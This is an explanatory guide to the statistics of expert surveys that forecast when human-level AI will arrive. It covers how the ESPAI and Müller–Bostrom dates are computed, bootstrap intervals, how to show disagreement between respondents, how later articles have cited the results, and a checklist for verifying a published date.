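A "median" date can also mean either the middle of respondents' own answers or the year when an averaged probability curve reaches 50%. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) uses the first meaning, and its median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents 2047 as a "median estimate" of when HLMI becomes 50% likely, but that date comes from an averaged curve, so it isn't directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's results.

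The 2023 survey's closest match to Müller and Bostrom's results is its median answers in the fixed-probabilities format, 2043 for a 50% chance and 2073 for 90%, which are almost the same as the dates Müller and Bostrom collected a decade earlier. Comparing Müller and Bostrom's 90% date with the 80% date on the averaged HLMI curve, 2110, would instead suggest that researchers had become far more doubtful. Even the matched comparison shows only that two different groups gave similar answers.

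## Reporting the result and checking someone else's

The charts in the ESPAI papers show a thin shaded band around the averaged curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows only how precisely the survey estimates the researchers' average, though a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of their opinions. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues computed it by *bootstrapping*, which means reusing one sample to estimate how much the result would vary from sample to sample.

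1. From the n respondents, draw n at random, putting each person back after the draw. Some people come up several times and others never. Each person's three answers stay together.
2. Fit a curve to each person drawn and average the curves. A person's fitted curve never changes, so in practice the software only repeats the averaging.
3. Record the average probability for every year.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
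5. For each year, sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The ones that remain span the ribbon.

### Why the ribbon is thin

The 95% confidence interval for a group's average probability for some year extends about 1.96 × s / √n on either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities and n is the number of people. Probabilities range from 0 to 100%, so s is at most 50 points, which happens when half the group says 0% and the other half says 100%. Even with that much disagreement, the interval for the 1,714 people who answered on high-level machine intelligence in 2023 would extend only 2.4 points each way.

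The middle 70% of the fixed-years answers for 2043 ran from 4% to 75%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 34 points and a margin of error of 1.6 points either way on the average. The averaged curve rises by about one and a half points a year around 2047, so a different sample would typically move the 50% date by no more than about a year. The two answer formats taken separately give 50% dates of 2040 and 2057, both far outside that range.

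The bootstrap can't pick up this difference because it repeats the survey with the same questions, mix of formats, family of curves and averaging rule. It also treats the respondents as a random sample of researchers, although 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part.

A larger version of the panel shows how the ribbon differs from the spread of opinion. Suppose a third of a group shares Dan's forecast, a third Eva's and a third Finn's. Their probabilities of human-level AI within 31 years of the survey are 89%, 51% and 10%, which average 50%.

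| Range | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap interval for the average at 31 years | 46.4% to 53.6% | 48.9% to 51.1% |
| Middle half of the individual probabilities at 31 years | 10% to 89% | 10% to 89% |
| Time from 25% to 75% on the averaged curve | 10 to 113 years | 10 to 113 years |

Only the bootstrap interval shrinks as the group grows. It shrank between survey rounds, when the number of answers on HLMI rose from roughly 470 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023. That increase would make the interval a little over half as wide. Under the chart in their 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower interval reflects the larger sample and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

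The papers show the range in the last row of the table as horizontal bars on their charts of milestones. Each bar runs from the year when the averaged curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint describes the bars as the participants' combined uncertainty, as distinct from estimation uncertainty. The bars mix each person's own doubt with the disagreement between people, so they don't measure disagreement alone.

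The 2.4-point limit applies only to an average. A median curve's bootstrap interval can be much wider when opinion is as polarised as it is on FAOL in 2080 and 2100.

### Showing the disagreement

The earlier papers showed some of the disagreement by drawing a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves behind the average. Adamczewski drops the bootstrap interval, which he considers secondary in samples this large, and shades the area containing the middle half of the individual curves. In his merged result, this band runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103.

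He chose the middle half of the individual curves because a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the entire chart, and he found even 70% too wide to be useful. His band leaves out half of the respondents, a quarter above it and a quarter below, and anyone who reproduces the chart should say so.

Some of the band's width comes from the wording of the questions, because the band pools people who were asked about tasks with people who were asked about occupations. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. Adamczewski looked at the fixed-years answers about retail salespeople, a far more concrete subject than HLMI, and found that the middle half of the probabilities for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%.

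Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% answered "not much" while only 10% answered "a lot".

### One year, two points or a band

| Form of headline | Example from the 2023 answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One year | A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | How quickly the probability rises, and how far people disagree |
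| Two points | A 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110 | How far people disagree |
| Curve with a band | The merged median curve with the middle half shaded | The views of the people outside the band |

The choice between mean and median affects the 50% year less than any other point on the curve. But readers can't tell from that year alone whether a forecast is concentrated around 2047 or spread over a century. Reporting two points helps, provided they are on opposite sides of the median. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI, 2027 and 2047. Someone who saw only those might guess that the curve reaches 90% around 2067, but it doesn't reach even 80% until 2110.

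Adamczewski advises against reducing the results to the median year if at all possible, and he suggests wordings of three lengths. In the longest, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It also mentions substantial disagreement and gives the range for the middle half of experts at both dates. The medium-length version keeps the two dates and their probabilities but drops the disagreement. In the shortest, experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". He adds that 2050 and 2100 would do just as well as the exact years, which fits the advice in AI Impacts' FAQ to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

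He concedes that "the median expert" is a big simplification, since nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103. His wordings also leave out several other things:

- They don't give the year of the survey, and a later round now exists.
- They don't mention that the answers on tasks and occupations, published separately, have 50% dates 69 years apart.
- They quote the 20% and 80% dates, which depend heavily on his choice of the median. With the mean, they would be about 2036 and some time after 2150.
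- The shortest version gives no probabilities, so the reader can't know that the merged curve puts a 40% chance on dates outside the range.

An analyst who prefers to report the question wordings separately could write that researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave machines, on average, a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110. The analyst could add that other researchers in the same survey, who were asked about every occupation instead, gave on average a 50% chance by 2116.

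Including the words "on average" helps prevent readers from thinking that half of researchers expect HLMI by 2047, since an average of 50% doesn't show how many people are above or below it. A claim about half of the researchers has to be based on the median answers, which depend on the question format. Half of the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2043, but for the fixed-years group that year was 2063. "Expect" is also too strong for people who gave exactly 50%, because they think HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived by then.

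### How others have cited the 2023 survey

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2024 preprint, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Eleven gave no figures from the survey, one gave forecasts for two narrow tasks, and one gave only the estimates of extinction risk. The other seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and none gave only the FAOL date.

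Even if these seven articles were a random sample, the true share of such articles that give only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. They weren't, because they came from the top of a ranked list and all date from 2024. The count is still reasonable evidence that articles cite HLMI more often. A reader who sees only the HLMI date sees the earlier of two very different forecasts.

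The post *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* passed on Adamczewski's report and his suggested wording. The title makes sense for people who had heard only of 2047, because his merged 50% date is 2073. But 2073 is 43 years earlier than the published FAOL date of 2116.

The summary of the 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is more complete than most of the articles Adamczewski checked. It gives 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and a footnote discusses the gap. But it sets 2047 beside other methods' central estimates in the 2030s and omits the survey's 10% date, 2027, which was a year away when the review appeared. The review recommends that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around point estimates. For that purpose, a 10% chance within a year matters at least as much as the median.

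The review also describes FAOL as requiring both capability and economic deployment. The survey defines FAOL by feasibility alone, so a reader of the review would wrongly conclude that the two questions were designed to differ in this way and that this difference explains the gap.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth round's results as though every respondent had estimated the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely, but only about half of them get that question. It also reports that the time horizon shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042.

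### Rerunning the 2023 analysis

Anyone can check a date from the 2023 survey by recomputing it. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers and the full set of questions, and AI Impacts links to the dataset from its page on the survey. Adamczewski's open-source Python program includes the data and automated tests. Users set the questions, family of curves, loss function and aggregation rule in a configuration, so they can try a different method without rewriting the program.

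A sensible first run uses HLMI alone, with gamma curves, squared error and the mean of the CDFs. It should give a 50% date of 2047 or very close to it. The user can then change one setting at a time and note how far the 20%, 50% and 80% dates move. For FAOL, a result a few years away from the published 2116 isn't necessarily a mistake, since Adamczewski's run gave 2110.

### Checking a published date

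A reader with only the published paper or a news report can still check most of the choices behind a date. The checks below start with the question the researchers were asked, because even a well-computed date doesn't answer the reader's question if it is for a different milestone.

1. **The question.** Find the exact wording in the questionnaire. Check whether it covers tasks or occupations, whether it asks about feasibility or actual use, and what it tells respondents to assume. Definitions vary even under the same name. According to the 2017 paper, Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues pointed out that less demanding definitions like this one should give earlier dates than theirs.
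2. **The answer formats.** Look for the number of formats, how the organisers assigned them and what weight each has in the result. If the paper pools formats without reporting them separately, the date could hide a gap as large as the 17 years in the 2023 survey.
3. **The fitted curve.** Find the family, the loss function and some measure of how many answers the curves fit badly. Then compare the published date with the longest horizon in the questionnaire. If the date is later, it may depend heavily on the formula.
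4. **The combining rule.** "Mixture", "linear pool" and "mean distribution" all refer to the mean of CDFs. The word "median" on its own doesn't settle the matter, but the date itself can help. People tend to type round numbers, so a median of raw answers is usually something like 20 or 50 years. A result of 24 years more likely comes from fitted curves.
5. **The extreme answers.** Check what the analyst did with 0%, 100% and "never", and how many people the exclusions removed. If the analyst averaged years, look for the number that replaced "never". If the analyst averaged odds, look for the winsorizing limit.
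6. **The interval.** The caption should explain whether the range is a bootstrap interval, the spread of individual curves or two points on the combined curve. If it doesn't, the width is a good clue. With more than a thousand respondents, a bootstrap interval around an averaged curve is only a few percentage points wide, while a band showing even half of the individual curves would fill much of the chart.
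7. **The comparison.** When a paper compares its date with another survey's, go through the first six checks for both. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues describe their HLMI results as similar to other judgment-based forecasts, including 2043 from Samotsvety and 2040 from Ajeya Cotra. The first comes from a small panel of forecasters and the second from one person's post about her own timelines, so the similarity is weak confirmation. In the 2017 paper they compared their respondents with Walsh's, whose medians were 2061 and 2065, and used 2057 for their own group although their headline date was 2061. A footnote calls the gap a difference in medians, so 2057 is probably the middle of the respondents' individual dates, which is the right figure to compare with Walsh's.
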